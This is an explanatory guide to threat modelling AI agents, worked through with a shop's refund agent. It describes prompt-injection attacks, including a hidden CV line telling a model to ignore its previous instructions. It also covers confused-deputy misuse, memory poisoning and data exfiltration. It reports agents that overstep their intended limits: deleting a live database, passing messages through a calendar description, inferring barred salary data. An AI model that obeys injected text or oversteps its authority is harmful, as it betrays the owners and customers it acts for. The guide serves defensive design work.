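# Threat modelling for AI agents before deployment, and how well security controls work when they are added later

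## What threat modelling is and how an AI agent differs from other software

Threat modelling means working out, before a system goes into use, what it can reach, what could go wrong and which controls it needs. The results go into a written threat model, which also records what the system protects, which controls its builders will use and how they will check them. Software companies have worked this way since the late 1990s. The practice now has to cover AI agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots) chooses which tools to call and acts on the results.

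### Agents and their authority

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or issuing a refund. A credential is a password, key or token that lets the agent use another system. For example, an online shop might set up an agent to answer customer email, with a mailbox token to read messages, a database password to look up orders and a payments key to send refunds. The owner intends it to refund the occasional broken item, but the payments key works for any order and any amount, so the agent could refund every sale the shop has made. That ability is part of the agent's authority, which is everything it can do with its tools and credentials, whether or not anyone intended it.

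Definitions of "agent" vary slightly. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", ordinary code that equips the model with tools for "discretionary actions". NIST limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which left out chatbots that only answer. In reply, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) wrote that the term has no settled definition yet and proposed a working definition of agents as systems that determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for security purposes. Both would include the shop's agent and exclude a program that drafted replies for a clerk to send.

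### The four questions

Most current threat modelling hangs on four questions. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, gives them as:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Teams usually answer the first question with a drawing of the system and the data that moves through it. According to *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024), the phrase "working on" in that question keeps attention on the part that is changing now, while "building" would invite a team to reopen everything already built. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, developed the questions between 2006 and 2014. He also kept the second one free of jargon so that people who have never heard of a formal checklist can answer it.

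A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or passing it to someone else. The shop could cap refunds inside the payments service, take the refund tool away, accept the possible losses or insure against them. In Shostack's own version, the fourth question is whether "we" did a good job. It began as a near-mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. His colleagues on the Manifesto added "enough" for organisations just starting out. Shostack accepts the reason but thinks the change draws attention away from the long view, partly because "good enough" is hard to define.

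On 1 April 1999, the Microsoft engineers Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out a checklist of six kinds of threat in *The threats to our products* and urged every product team to use it during design. The checklist is called STRIDE, after the threats' initials: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). The paper ran in an internal Microsoft journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for over a decade. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a method the company built on STRIDE and data flow diagrams for people who are not security experts. The method was part of the processes Microsoft applied to all products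 with significant security or privacy risks.

Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A vulnerability is a property that makes harm possible, an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it, and a threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect. This definition of a threat is useful for agents because it includes events that aren't malicious.

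The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Tufts University dates to 2020, contributed more to attitudes towards threat modelling than to its techniques. It recommends "early and frequent analysis" and puts continuous refinement above a single delivery. It therefore strongly supports starting early but does not treat an early threat model as finished.

Sources differ somewhat on how far established threat modelling methods apply to agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a threat landscape that "did not fit existing frameworks". Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber security agencies from five countries, is more conservative. It says that AI systems are IT systems and that organisations should handle their risks within existing security frameworks. Most respondents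 to NIST's request for information seem to hold a position between these two. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats, and equally wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The four questions of threat modelling also apply to agents because they are not specific to any technology, though agents change how hard they are to answer.

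### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software generally keeps commands separate from the data they work on. If a website instead pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Security specialists call this SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

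Language models have no equivalent separation. The scaffolding combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any tool output into one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may do so, because the hidden line is in the same prompt as the recruiter's instruction.

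This is prompt injection, in which the model reads a piece of text and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and only plants text that the system will later read. Anyone who can email the shop can try it. As Anthropic points out, a manipulated agent takes a bad action rather than just producing a bad answer as a chatbot would, and every extra tool is another way for hostile text to come in.

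Developers can train a model to give priority to genuine instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan it for attacks. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. He bases this on how current models work, and only tests can show how often attacks succeed against a given defence. His argument does suggest that threat modellers should examine an agent's prompt, because it contains a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary and warns that assumptions about what to trust build up there unnoticed.

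### Actions chosen at run time

Someone reviewing a conventional refund program can read the code and list the conditions for a refund. The shop's agent has no such list, because the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, and the same email can lead to different steps on different days. The trade group BSA told NIST that agents' switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

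Rare behaviour also matters more than it may seem. Microsoft notes that something an AI system does once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global deployment. It therefore advises teams to rank threats by severity and use likelihood only to decide what form the response takes. A shop that handles forty emails a day would see rare behaviour far less often, but refunding every order even once would still be unacceptable.

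Nobody can list in advance what an agent will do, but listing what it has the authority to do is easier. That authority, rather than the agent's intended function, is therefore the natural starting point for its threat model.

Because an agent chooses its actions at run time, it can also cause harm during an ordinary task, when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic gives three examples. An agent told to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person" deletes both sets, when the user wanted to delete only the overlap, though the wording arguably supports the agent's reading. An agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. In each case the agent stays within its permissions and pursues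 the user's goal.

Anthropic argues that NIST's existing frameworks have no category for such events, because they assume either an outside attacker or a person misusing the system on purpose. The complaint looks fair for incident handling, since the definition Anthropic cites applies to acts "without lawful authority" and the calendar agent had been given access to the calendar. It is weaker for threat modelling, because Kohnfelder and Garg counted accidents as threats in 1999, and NIST's own request lists harm from uncompromised models as one of its three areas of concern. Still, a team that takes "threat" to mean only hackers will miss these events.

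### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An agent acts with authority that someone delegated to it, and delegating authority to software caused problems long before language models existed. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper about events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could ask it to write debugging output to a file of their choice. Hardy's team also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to anything in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did,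 so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy says the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when somebody added the permission. The compiler was acting for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority leads into misusing its own authority.

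The shop's agent fits the description closely. A customer cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, and it reads text that the customer writes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a larger, hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at initial deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because every action in them came from a trusted identity.

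Tymshare could repair the compiler in Hardy's case because a programmer could go to each place where it wrote a file and specify whose authority applied. Nobody can rely on a language model to keep different parties' authority separate in this way, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises assuming that the confusion will sometimes happen and limiting the damage. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is simple, but it would stop the shop's agent from sending refunds while reading a stranger's email, and refunds were half the reason for having the agent.

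### When a control arrives, and what kind it is

Two distinctions are easy to merge when people discuss how to secure such a system.

Builders choose a designed-in control before release, while they can still change the system's structure around it. A retrofitted control is added after the system is in use, often after an incident.

Controls also differ in type. A structural control works through code or permissions outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. If the payments service rejects any refund above £50, a malicious email can't obtain £500 in one payment, even if it fools the model. A filter inspects text or actions and tries to recognise the bad ones. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them. Some controls don't fit either type. Training a model to resist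 injected text changes the model itself, and requiring a person to approve each large refund combines a structural control with that person's ability to spot a bad request.

A control's type does not depend on when it is added. The shop could add the £50 cap two years after launch, and it would bind just as firmly from then on. A phrase-blocking filter planned in the first design meeting would be as easy to get around as one added later. Structural controls have also been added late in practice. After the billing accident, Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. The call dealt with the original problem, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy preferred a redesign around capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use (his employer sold a system built on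 them). SQL injection was also addressed late, on a far greater scale. By David C's account, it was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few of the many websites that depended on databases had dealt with it. Better defaults then made it rare. The case shows that a structural fix can spread late and still work, but he does not separate old sites that were repaired from new ones that started out safe, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from retrofitting.

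Shostack's case for starting early is purely about timing, since a team that discovers risks late has fewer choices. The most common requests in the replies to NIST, as Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) lists them, are largely about the type of control. They include a deterministic enforcement layer (fixed rules in code, applied outside the model), credentials with a narrow scope, and least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the authority its task requires.

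Most claims about retrofitting, though, confuse how late a control is added with how fragile it is. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* contrasts good design with "fragile, last-mile controls", as though lateness and fragility were the same property. Microsoft's advice on designing mitigations into the architecture groups least privilege and lists of permitted calls with checking and redacting outputs, which is a filter however early a team installs it.

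There is a plausible reason why controls added late tend to be ones that depend on recognising attacks. An agent's permissions and interfaces are hard to change once other systems depend on them, while a filter can be put in front of the agent without changing anything else. If teams in a hurry mostly choose filters, retrofitted controls will have a poor record even if delay itself does no harm. Comparing a permission scheme from the design stage with a filter added the week after a breach therefore can't show whether the timing or the type of control made the difference. Interpreting evidence about late controls requires knowing both when the control was added and whether it depended on recognising the attack.

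## Mapping an agent and listing what can go wrong

To answer the first two of the four questions, a team needs a map of the agent and a list of threats to it. The shop's support agent is small enough to work through in full. It reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds, and the owner wants it to handle most customers without help.

### Drawing the data flows

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: boxes for people and outside systems, circles for running programs, parallel lines for stored data, and arrows for data that moves between them. Put into words, the arrows for the shop's agent are:

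1. A customer sends an email, which arrives in the support mailbox.
2. The scaffolding fetches the message with the mailbox token and adds it to a prompt, after the owner's instructions.
3. The prompt goes to the model, which runs on a supplier's computers.
4. The model returns a tool call, such as a request to look up an order.
5. The scaffolding queries the order database and adds the result to the prompt.
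6. The model returns a call for a refund, which the scaffolding sends to the payments service with the payments key.
7. The payments service moves the money and returns a receipt, which also goes into the prompt.
8. The model writes a reply and the scaffolding emails it to the customer.
9. The scaffolding copies every step into a log.

This is one typical run. The model can look up orders, issue refunds and send replies in any order and any number of times, so a complete diagram would need an arrow for every call it could make. Even this short version shows that customers' names and addresses go to the model's supplier with almost every prompt, and that the log builds up a second copy of them. An owner thinking about email and refunds could easily overlook both.

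Diagrams of real agents get large quickly. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran their own code scanner on a sample assistant with five tools and found 24 assets with 169 data flows between them. Anyone drawing the diagram by hand has to leave out most of these flows. The flows to keep are the ones that carry a credential or connect parties with different interests.

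A data-flow diagram also doesn't show how much harm each call could do, so for an agent it helps to add a table with a row for each tool. For example, the owner might have given the agent the shop website's database password, and the lookup tool might run any query the model writes.

| Tool | Credential | Data it reaches | Who can write to its input | Can the shop undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
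| Read email | Mailbox token | Every message and attachment in the support mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Reading changes nothing |
| Send reply | Mailbox token | Anything in the prompt, sent to any address | The model, influenced by everything in the prompt | No |
| Look up order | Website's database password | Names, addresses and purchases of all customers | The model, influenced by everything in the prompt | A lookup changes nothing, but reversing a deletion takes a backup |
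| Issue refund | Payments key | Every past payment, for any amount | The model, influenced by everything in the prompt | Only if the customer agrees to pay again |

The owner described three functions, but the table has four rows because replying to customers is also a tool, and a way for data to leave the shop. The lookup tool can do more than look up records, because it uses the website's password, which also allows changing and deleting them.

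The fourth column matters more for an agent than for ordinary software. In a conventional refund program, the input to the payment step comes from a form that a programmer designed. Here the model writes every call from a prompt that contains an email from a stranger, so the sender can influence every row of the table.

### Trust boundaries that move

Three of the shop's trust boundaries stay where they are. They lie between the public and the mailbox, between the shop and the model's supplier, and between the scaffolding and the payments service, which accepts any request with a valid key.

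The prompt also has a trust boundary inside it, which separates more than two kinds of content. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into five parts. It treats the task, the policy on what the model may disclose, and the format of the tool call as trusted. The customer's profile is trusted as data, but its presence doesn't give the model permission to send it anywhere. A memo that an attacker could influence is untrusted. The distinction between seeing data and sending it applies to the shop, whose agent needs a customer's address to discuss a delivery but has no reason to send it to anyone else.

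The researchers then tested whether models followed these labels. Each model had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer, and the memo listed details such as age and income bracket as required for the offer. In the 90 runs where the policy restricted those details, the models included them in the tool call 40 times. Under the strictest policy, they still did so in 8 of 30 runs. These were single prompts with made-up data, and nothing left the test machine, so the counts don't show how often deployed agents leak data. They do suggest that labelling the parts of a prompt is more reliable as an aid to threat modelling than as a way to restrain the model.

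Leath and Huang go further and argue that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic, because the model's output at run time determines which of them are crossed. In the shop, for example, customers can type a delivery note at checkout, such as a request to leave the parcel with a neighbour. The note goes into the order database, which the owner thinks of as the shop's own data. When the agent looks up that order, the note enters the prompt, and for the rest of that run the database is a channel from a stranger to the model. An order without a note opens no such channel. Data can also travel from the database to the outside world, along a route that no programmer wrote, if the model pastes an order record into a reply.

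"Dynamic" is a slight overstatement, though. The model chooses which boundaries to cross in a given run, but the agent's authority determines which ones it can cross at all, and a team can draw all of those in advance. This is much harder when the tools themselves can change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, lets an agent discover tools that an outside server offers. If the shop connected its agent to such a server, whoever ran the server could add a row to the table by offering a new tool.

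### STRIDE on three elements

Once the shop has drawn its map, it can use STRIDE to prompt ideas for its list of threats. The team takes one element of the map at a time and looks for an example of each of STRIDE's six kinds of threat. It might list the threats below for the customer's email, the agent and the order database.

| Threat | Customer's email | The agent | The order database |
|---|---|---|---|
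| Spoofing | Someone writes from an address that resembles a real customer's | Another program uses the mailbox token and passes for the agent | The lookup tool connects to a copy that someone set up in the database's place |
| Tampering | A sender doctors a photograph of a "broken" item | Someone edits the owner's instructions to the model | Someone changes an order's status from delivered to lost |
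| Repudiation | A customer denies having asked for a refund | The log has the refund but not the email behind it | The website and the agent share a password, so nobody can tell which of them changed a record |
| Information disclosure | Card details in a message go to the model's supplier | A reply to one customer contains another's address | One leaked password opens every order |
| Denial of service | Thousands of messages block the queue | A message keeps the agent working in circles and runs up the supplier's bill | A badly written query slows down the website |
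| Elevation of privilege | The model takes a line in a message for an instruction from the owner | A customer obtains a refund that only the owner should approve | The lookup tool deletes records |

Most of these cells describe problems that any online shop has, which is a reason to begin with STRIDE. The shared password is a weakness the owner might not have noticed without trying to fill in the repudiation row. STRIDE also covers prompt injection, which fits well under elevation of privilege.

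The more serious objection is that reviewing components one at a time can miss attacks that take several steps. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes such a review of an office assistant. Mailbox access requires a login, the retrieval system filters documents, access controls protect the model, and each tool checks permissions, so every component passes. An attack like EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that needed no click from the victim, could still succeed. A hostile message enters by the normal route, changes the model's objective, and causes the model to collect data and send it out with tools it is permitted to use.

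Schneider also says that STRIDE catches the attack when a team applies it to the whole path. The weakness is therefore mainly the habit of checking parts separately. He suggests following hostile text through five zones: input channels, the model's planning, the tools, stored memory, and messages between agents. In the shop, a path might start with a delivery note, continue with a plan to "correct" an earlier mistake, and end with a refund. The agent keeps no memory between customers and exchanges no messages with other agents, so the last two zones are empty until the owner changes that.

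Whether other criticisms of STRIDE apply depends on who is doing the modelling. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, lists several gaps, including poisoned training data, theft of the model through repeated queries, and agents that secretly coordinate. A company that trains its own models has to consider all of these. The shop rents a model and runs one agent, so for now these threats mostly concern its supplier.

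The names of STRIDE's categories also direct attention towards intruders, although a mistaken deletion damages data much as deliberate tampering would.

### Layers and lists made for agents

Huang's alternative is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, and the team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that spread between layers.

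| Layer | In the shop | A threat to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The supplier's language model | A new version follows the owner's instructions less closely |
| 2. Data operations | The order database | Delivery notes carry hostile text |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The scaffolding and the code libraries it uses | A library update contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server that holds the credentials | An intruder copies the payments key |
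| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log and any tests | Customers' addresses leak through the log |
| 6. Security and compliance | Privacy duties and any AI that guards the agent | The guard lets a hostile message through |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Customers, the payments service and other firms' agents | Someone's program poses as the shop's agent |

The main benefit is coverage. A team tracing an attack from an email to a refund would not examine the code libraries, and few people would think to check whether customer data could leak through the log. Schneider uses MAESTRO this way, to check for blind spots after the team has found its attack paths by other means.

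The layers are less useful for classifying threats. Huang lists thirteen threats in layer 7, including the misuse of tools, the manipulation of an agent's goals, false reviews in agent marketplaces and the manipulation of agents' prices. A year later, Leath and Huang put the agent's use of tools in layer 4, which originally meant the computers the agent runs on. A team could reasonably put a fraudulent refund in either layer, so the choice isn't worth much time.

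The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, instead publishes catalogues of threats. The longest one for agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), describes seventeen threats. OWASP chose not to follow STRIDE or MAESTRO in it because it thought a methodology could put newcomers off. Readers answer a series of questions about their agent and skip the threats that don't apply. For instance, memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for later use, can't affect an agent that doesn't rely on stored memory.

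The shop's owner can skip that threat today, but it would apply if the agent were given a memory. In OWASP's example, an attacker corrupts the refund policy in the shared memory of a customer service system, and other agents then apply the false policy to their own customers. Another example, about expense claims, shows how having the owner approve refunds could fail. The attacker makes the agent send thousands of trivial approval requests until the reviewers stop reading them, and the expensive fraudulent ones are approved with the rest.

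*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced in December 2025, is a shorter OWASP list for agents. Six of its ten entries include a named incident, such as EchoLeak for the hijacking of an agent's goal, which makes it a good list to show an owner who doubts that these failures happen.

Security teams that already track attackers may prefer MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker wants at a given stage) and technique (how they get it). Analysts can use it to describe an attack on the shop's agent in the same terms they use for other intrusions. It is little help with accidents, because every entry starts from an adversary's behaviour.

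### Tests for a dangerous combination

Long lists of threats take time to read, but Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test that takes a minute. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three whenever it answers an email. Removing the refund tool would not change that, although most people would regard refunds as the dangerous part.

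Schneider recommends applying the test to every type of session an agent runs and removing one of the three wherever they occur together. For example, the shop might also have the agent write a weekly sales summary for the owner. That session passes if it reads only totals and sends nothing outside, even though it uses the same model.

Willison's test is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who only wants money. In October 2025, Meta published a broader version called the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property includes issuing refunds as well as sending emails. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise.

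An agent that passes the Rule of Two can still do harm. If the shop's agent read no email and worked only from the owner's typed instructions, it would have two of the three properties and could still refund every order because of a misunderstanding. The two tests are good at catching a particular structural mistake, and a team could apply them before it has drawn anything, but they can't replace the rest of the list.

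### Harm with no attacker

Neither test covers a failure without an attacker, and the catalogues handle such failures unevenly. OWASP's seventeen threats include one, "misaligned and deceptive behaviours", that can arise without direct malicious input. OWASP analyses three sample systems, but only the home security camera has an example without an attacker, where the agent approves suspicious requests for access to avoid complaints from users. In the examples for the office assistant and the expense system, someone exploits the agent.

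Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the best-known accident, in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database, under "rogue agents". It is more useful to ask why the agent could reach the live database, but that label may lead readers to look for a rebellious model instead.

The shop could have several failures of this kind:

- After maintenance, a setting points the lookup tool at last month's copy of the order database. The agent finds dozens of parcels that apparently never arrived and refunds customers who have since received them.
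- The payments service is slow to respond, the agent concludes that the refund failed, and it issues a second one.
- During a postal strike the owner adds the instruction "refund anyone whose parcel is late", with a handful of people in mind. Several hundred qualify.
- A customer asks why an order failed, and the agent helpfully pastes in a technical error message that contains the database password.

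Something close to the last case has happened at scale. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for AI agents at Uber. The system found hundreds of credentials that had inadvertently left the company's network through the use of agents.

In each of these cases the agent makes a call that its permissions allow, so a search for forbidden actions will miss them. A team can find many of them by taking each row of the tool table and changing one detail of a normal call, so that it affects the wrong record, uses the wrong amount, or happens too many times or too late. For the refund tool alone, this produces the first three items above. The exercise needs no knowledge of attackers, and an employee who has handled refunds by hand would probably be better at it than a security specialist.

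### One attack tree

For the threats that do involve an attacker, a tree helps to show which steps depend on each other. The attacker's goal goes at the top, with the ways of reaching it underneath. Some branches are alternatives, and others need every step to succeed. For a refund that the shop doesn't owe, the tree looks like this:

- **Goal: obtain a refund the shop does not owe** (any one branch is enough)
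  - Have the agent issue it (all three steps needed)
    - Get text in front of the model, in an email or a delivery note
    - Have the model act on it, either as an instruction or as a true account of a lost parcel
    - Have the payments service accept the amount and the recipient
  - Use the payments key without the agent (both steps needed)
    - Obtain the key from the server, the log or a member of staff
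    - Have the payments service accept the amount and the recipient
  - Have the owner approve it (both steps needed)
    - Have the agent pass the request to the owner
    - Rely on the owner not checking it

The first branch contains two attacks, prompt injection and ordinary lying. In the second, a customer falsely claims that a parcel never came and the agent believes it. A control that recognises injected instructions would not stop the lie, because the email contains no instruction. The shop loses the same amount of money in both cases.

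Two branches also depend on the payments service accepting the request, so a limit there would affect both a hijacked agent and someone using a stolen key. Schneider calls such places choke points and builds trees largely to find them. Each tree covers only one goal, so the shop would need a separate one for stolen customer data.

### Ranking the threats

The shop now has a list of several dozen threats and a small budget. Following Microsoft's advice to rank by severity, the owner would put mass refunds first, whether caused by an attacker or a misread instruction, because they could close the business and the money is hard to recover. Disclosure of many customers' data comes next because it can't be undone. Deleted order records also rank high, unless there is a backup, which would put them much lower. Single wrongful refunds will be the most common problem, but they rank near the bottom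 because every shop already tolerates some.

Incident counts are a limited basis for ranking threats, as the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten for language model applications shows. Prompt injection came first for the third time, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, since they would also be low if few attackers had tried.

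Expert judgement and the incident record agree better on other entries. "Excessive agency", meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than a task needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, whose company sells security for agents, said in the announcement from OWASP (2026) that the two agreed most clearly on this entry. For the shop, that supports giving more attention to the payments key and the website's database password than to the exact wording of hostile emails.

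Likelihood does have to come in somewhere, and test results usually express it as a rate per attempt. Such a rate can look reassuringly small. Suppose tests find that a hostile email succeeds against the shop's agent 1% of the time. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 0.01) and the attacker sends 100 (*n* = 100), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th email, and sending emails costs the attacker nothing.

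The same formula applies to accidents. At forty emails a day the agent handles 14,600 a year. If it makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 emails, the chance of at least one in a year is about 77%.

But real attempts are seldom independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. An attacker who sends the same email a hundred times to a model that always gives the same answer has in effect made one attempt. The 1% may also be an average over very different systems. If one shop in a hundred has a fault that lets the attack through every time and the rest are immune, the average rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen shop still have only a 1% chance of succeeding at all. A watchful owner may also block the sender after a few strange messages.

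The chance of at least one success is higher if a persistent attacker learns from each failure. For example, if the attacker succeeds 1% of the time in the first fifty attempts and 3% in the next fifty, that chance rises to about 87%.

Systems can differ widely. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, half of the 120 runs disclosed protected details, but the share ranged from 20.8% to 75.0% depending on the model. Those figures are rough, with only 24 runs per model, but a shop that planned around the 50% average could be badly wrong about its own agent. The 63% is therefore best treated as a rough indication of scale. A threat with a low success rate per attempt and an irreversible result still belongs near the top of the list.

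### Overlap and ageing

These methods repeat each other a lot, though they are often presented as new. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call OWASP's taxonomy of threats to agents the first of its kind. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) claims to provide the first unified threat model for the field. It covers four domains and over thirty attack techniques, and it also includes prompt injection.

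Entries also overlap within single lists. OWASP mentions agent hijacking, in which hostile data takes over an agent, under both "tool misuse" and "goal manipulation". One malicious email to the shop could therefore count as two or more threats, so the number of entries a team has ticked off is a poor measure of how safe its agent is.

A related criticism, included in Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI*, is that most of the fifteen threats in OWASP's first version also occur in chatbots and are already in OWASP's other lists. OWASP partly concedes this, describing its entries as either new threats or agent versions of old ones. Including an old threat is reasonable where an agent's ability to act changes the consequences. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy misleads one customer, but an agent can also pay refunds under the invented policy.

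OWASP has also published crosswalks, tables that match the entries of one framework to those of another. Schneider uses one from May 2026 that links the agent top ten to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, so that a team can go from a threat in its tree to a requirement an auditor will recognise. He stresses the document's warning that a match "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". AIUC-1's publisher revises the standard every quarter, and Schneider found that the crosswalk cited a requirement on approving system changes that the standard had already marked as retired.

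The lists also go out of date. OWASP's has grown from fifteen threats to seventeen, with additions for protocols between agents and for compromised suppliers. OWASP says it checked the 2026 ranking for language model applications against thousands of real incidents. That should keep the priorities closer to real events, though with a delay, because incidents can be counted only after they happen and become public.

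A team's own threat model usually goes out of date faster than any published list. Leath and Huang consider this drift the main problem, since a developer can add a tool or reword the agent's instructions in an afternoon. They propose scanning the code at every change, showing developers only the new threats, and blocking changes that introduce critical ones. They are promoting their own scanner, and they give no figures to support their claim that teams behave differently with it. The idea still makes sense for the shop, where adding a tool would mean adding a row to the table and rechecking the tree.

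However, a code scan can't detect everything that matters. Leath and Huang say their scanner concentrates on the first three layers of MAESTRO. It would detect that the owner had given the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, but probably not that the supplier had replaced the model with a new version under the same name, or that staff had begun pasting customers' phone messages into the order notes.

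## Turning the list of threats into controls

The shop's owner now has to decide what to do about the ranked threats. One control rarely covers a threat completely, so the table lists at least two controls for each main threat.

| Threat | Controls |
|---|---|
| Mass refunds, from an attack or a misread instruction | Narrow refund tool, daily spending limit, delay before money moves |
| Disclosure of customers' data | Credentials limited to one customer, fixed recipients for replies, limits on outgoing connections |
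| Deleted or altered orders | Read-only lookup tool, backups |
| Theft of the payments key | Gateway that keeps the key on another machine, isolated execution |
| Single wrongful refunds | Check against the delivery company's record, owner's approval above £50 |
| Disputes about who did what | Separate identities, log |

### Narrow tools and a spending limit

The shop's lookup tool could take an order number and return the items, the price and the delivery status, instead of running any query the model writes. The refund tool could take only an order number and a reason. Its code would refund each order only once, to the card used for the purchase, and never for more than the price.

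The model then can't delete a record or pay a stranger, because it has no call that does either. The once-per-order rule also prevents double refunds when the payments service is slow. All this depends on ordinary code being correct. The drawback is that the owner has to handle unusual requests, such as a refund to a customer whose card has expired.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give a less obvious example. The standard `find` command for searching files can also run code on the files it finds, so they would replace it with a tool that only searches.

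Narrow tools also make other controls possible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool that sends an email has a clear meaning, while a click on a screen could log in, delete data or open a malicious site. A team can write a rule about who may receive email, but a general rule about clicking would be of little use. The shop's agent would be much harder to control if it worked through a browser instead of its four named tools.

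A limit of £300 a day stops mass refunds, provided that the payments service keeps the count and not the model. A narrow tool doesn't prevent them, since the agent could refund every order once and to the right card. The £50 cap doesn't either, because four hundred refunds of £30 would all pass it and cost the shop £12,000. The drawback of the daily limit is that during a postal strike, genuine claims would start to queue after the tenth £30 refund of the day.

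### Whose authority the agent uses

Giving the agent its own read-only database account, instead of the website's password, stops it from changing records and lets the shop distinguish its actions from the website's. For each email, the shop can also issue a short-lived credential that gives the agent access only to the sender's orders.

A control that depends on who wrote a message must verify the sender, because anyone can forge a sender's address. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking customers to log in before the agent takes an action such as starting a return, or keeping other customers' data out of the model's reach for the whole session. The login adds a step for every customer and shuts out someone asking about a gift that a relative ordered.

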